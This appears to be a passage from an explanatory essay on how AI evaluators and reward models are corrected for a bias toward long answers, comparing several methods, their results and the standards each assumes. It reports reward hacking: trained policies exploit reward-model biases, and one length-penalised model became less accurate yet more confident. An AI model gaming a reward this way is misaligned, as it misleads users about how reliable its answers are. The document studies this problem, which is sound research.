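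Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected ranking against votes in Chatbot Arena, which they call a "silver standard". The rank correlation between the benchmark and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for the increase is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Like Scale AI's users, the Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions side by side.

This test uses human preferences as the standard, including any preference for length. If the correction brings the benchmark closer to the votes, the GPT-4 judge probably favoured length more than the voters did. In that case, the correction adjusts for the judge's excess preference, and someone who defends the raters can accept it without conceding that anyone was wrong to like long answers.

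But the formula removes the whole effect of length, including any preference for longer answers that the voters share. If the aim is to match the voters, the best correction might remove only the amount by which the judge favors length more than they do. Dubois and colleagues tried two alternatives. One scaled the win rate by the difference in length, and the other averaged the results for longer and shorter answers separately. These reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.95, but neither was designed to keep the voters' own preference for length.

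Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which model is better apart from its wordiness, but less useful for someone deciding whether users should get the 600-word answer about sleep. If that answer is better because it explains how to keep regular hours while working shifts, the explanation also makes it longer, so the formula may treat the added value as an effect of length and remove it.

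A correction also creates a new score that someone can exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut most of one model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers had a win rate of only 3.7%. Without a safeguard, the formula attributed their losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%.

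### Separating style from substance in human votes

LMSYS, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to the human votes themselves. The ordinary Arena ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$ and fits these strengths to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a version with extra terms for style:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalise}\left(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\right)$$

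Here $f_k$ is the length of an answer in tokens or the number of lists, headings or bold passages in it, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature affects votes. Dividing by the sum expresses each difference as a proportion of the two answers' total. Before normalisation, a 600-word answer differs from a 100-word one by 0.71 but from a 500-word one by only 0.09.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

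The correction moved GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 6th place to 11th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS argues that the corrected strengths better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", but acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The votes don't record why people chose the longer answers, so they can't show whether length is a confounder, and the ranking's designers decided to count it as style.

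LMSYS also concedes that longer answers may be better in substance. For example, an answer that works through its reasoning may be longer and more often correct. The formula then counts part of that benefit as style, and Scale AI's ranking has the same problem. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting, but the post reports no test of the corrected ranking against an outside standard.

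Dubois and colleagues took the Arena's uncorrected votes as the standard their benchmark should match, while LMSYS, which cites their work as a precedent, corrected the votes. If the style-controlled ranking is the right one, the benchmark's 0.98 correlation with the uncorrected votes partly reflects a bias. Style control makes the ranking worse, however, if the uncorrected votes are right. LMSYS published both rankings, so readers can pick the one that fits their purpose.

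### Correcting length differently for each question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to corrections that always treat length as a nuisance. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They take human choices as the standard, as do Bharadwaj and colleagues, who checked their correction against people's judgments.

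Their alternative keeps the two heads of ODIN and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The reward model learns the weight $w(x)$ from the raters' choices, along with everything else. In ODIN, removing the length head effectively sets this weight to zero for every prompt. Bu and colleagues trained four reward models on WebGPT, one of them on data balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. They recorded how often each model scored the answer raters had rejected above the one they had chosen.

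| Reward model | Raters' choices predicted correctly | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Errors where raters chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing the data and using ODIN each more than doubled the errors in cases where raters had chosen the longer answer. Some increase is expected, since any reward model that relies less on length will miss more of these cases. Overall accuracy is therefore more informative, and it fell by three to four points, so both corrections made the reward model worse by the raters' standard.

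Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs only by which answer had won, though their labels, "length-sensitive" for the last column and "length-neutral" for the one before it, suggest two kinds of question. If raters chose a longer answer about garlic because the shorter one was wrong, that pair counts as length-sensitive. The table therefore doesn't show that the corrections fail on questions that call for detail. A separate test comes closer to showing this. Across four online forums, on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice, the adaptive model's reliance on length followed the pattern in human ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

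The adaptive method's advantage over no correction is small and inconsistent. It gained one point on WebGPT and 1.7 points on a set of multi-turn conversations, but lost 1.7 points on Stack's technical questions. It also did slightly worse than the uncorrected reward model when Bu and colleagues repeated the WebGPT experiment with two other base models. It beat ODIN and the balanced data every time, so the results support adapting the correction to the question over applying a uniform one, but not over making no correction.

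The policies trained on these reward models give the adaptive method more support. Its policy averaged 228 tokens, and the uncorrected policy averaged 261. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers 37% of the time and the uncorrected policy's 28%, and the rest were ties. Any bias GPT-4o has towards long answers would have worked against the adaptive policy. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won.

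An adaptive correction can learn that a question about sleep needs a longer answer than one about the capital of Australia. But the weight depends only on the prompt, so a beginner and a sleep physician who type the same question get the same correction. The method also learns raters' preferences for each kind of question, so if raters prefer 600 words on sleep and users would do better with 100, it will preserve the raters' preference.

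### Spurious by which standard

People who correct for length often call it a spurious feature, meaning one that goes along with quality without contributing to it. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines this formally. Length is spurious relative to a true reward $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T(y) \mid x,\ \text{the other features of } y\right]$$

does not depend on length. In other words, among answers to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature, the longer ones are on average no better or worse by $T$.

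The same feature can therefore be spurious by one standard and relevant by another. If raters prefer the longer of two otherwise matching answers about sleep, length is relevant to the raters' standard, but it could still be spurious by the standard of end users' interests if the extra words neither help nor hinder them. Whether length counts as relevant also depends on which other features are listed. Length may add nothing further if the list includes the number of useful tips, but otherwise the effect of the tips is attributed to length. The paper notes that length usually counts as relevant under this definition, partly because longer answers can be more comprehensive.

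According to the paper, anyone who targets a feature for removal is declaring it spurious. A company that penalises length therefore assumes a true reward in which length has no value of its own, even if nobody at the company has said what that reward is.

The paper also reports an experiment on what else a penalty can change. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against a recent reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, training four policies at each setting. The table compares the original model with the policies trained without a penalty and those trained with the 8-point penalty. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

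| | Before training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 170 (161–179) |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 62% (60–63) |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 84% (82–85) |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. With the largest penalty, the policy got more of these wrong but claimed more confidence in its answers, and that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The smaller penalty had similar but weaker effects. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because training stops exploiting one feature and starts exploiting another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

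The experiment shows that shortening answers can do harm, but it is a weak test of correcting verbosity because there was little excess length to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only about 12 tokens, and answers during training could not exceed 256 tokens. The largest penalty pushed answers well below their original length. A penalty that only brought answers back from 261 tokens to 198 might have fewer side effects.

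The experiment uses factual accuracy as its stand-in for the true reward. This standard is close to the end users' interests, since most people who ask a factual question want a correct answer. Judged by length alone, the penalty succeeded, and the multiple-choice scores did not reveal a problem either.

### What it would take to show that a correction worked

Let $\pi$ be the policy trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ the one trained on the corrected reward. For *Reward Bias Substitution*, a correction succeeds if

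$$J_T(\pi') - J_T(\pi) > 0$$

and the other spurious features, such as unwarranted confidence or flattery, are no more or less common than before. If the true reward falls or stays the same while one of those features changes, the bias has moved elsewhere. If the true reward falls and none of them changes, the correction went too far.

Most tests of reward models can't distinguish these outcomes because they use a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no score computed on such a set can, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The proof constructs four base policies for which the same corrected reward model gets identical test results. Training from one of them succeeds, while training from others shifts the bias or overcorrects. To distinguish the outcomes, one has to train a policy, or at least use the reward model to select among a policy's answers, and then examine the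 resulting answers.

The researchers re-tested a correction that adjusted scores after training so that they no longer rose with length. Across all the answers to a set of prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. This overall figure can mislead, because a policy learns from comparing answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four most recent reward models now penalised length, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. A reward model that prefers the shorter answers to each prompt can still look neutral overall if prompts with long answers also tend to get high scores.

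The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none gave the evidence needed to certify success. In five, including the one by Bu and colleagues, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of them this emerged only in the re-tests. Another twelve reported that trained policies improved but didn't track the other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the trained policy had improved. Corrections that lack this evidence may still have succeeded. Even complete evidence would certify a correction only by the standard that supplied $T$, so a judge such as GPT-4 that rewards thoroughness could approve a correction that leaves users with too much to read.

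The table lists the standard that each method assumes and the one that its designers tested it against.

| Method | Standard it assumes | Standard used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, from Chen and colleagues | Designers' intent: quality apart from length | Designers' intent, through a guideline that asked for brevity; also GPT-4's ratings at similar lengths |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval, from Dubois and colleagues | Designers' intent: a comparison at equal length | Raters' preference, through uncorrected Chatbot Arena votes |
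| Style control, from LMSYS | Designers' intent: substance apart from style | None outside the votes it corrects |
| Adaptive correction, from Bu and colleagues | Raters' preference, which varies with the question | Raters' preference, through choices in test data; also GPT-4o's ratings |
| Length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* | Any standard by which length has no value of its own | End users' interests, through factual accuracy |
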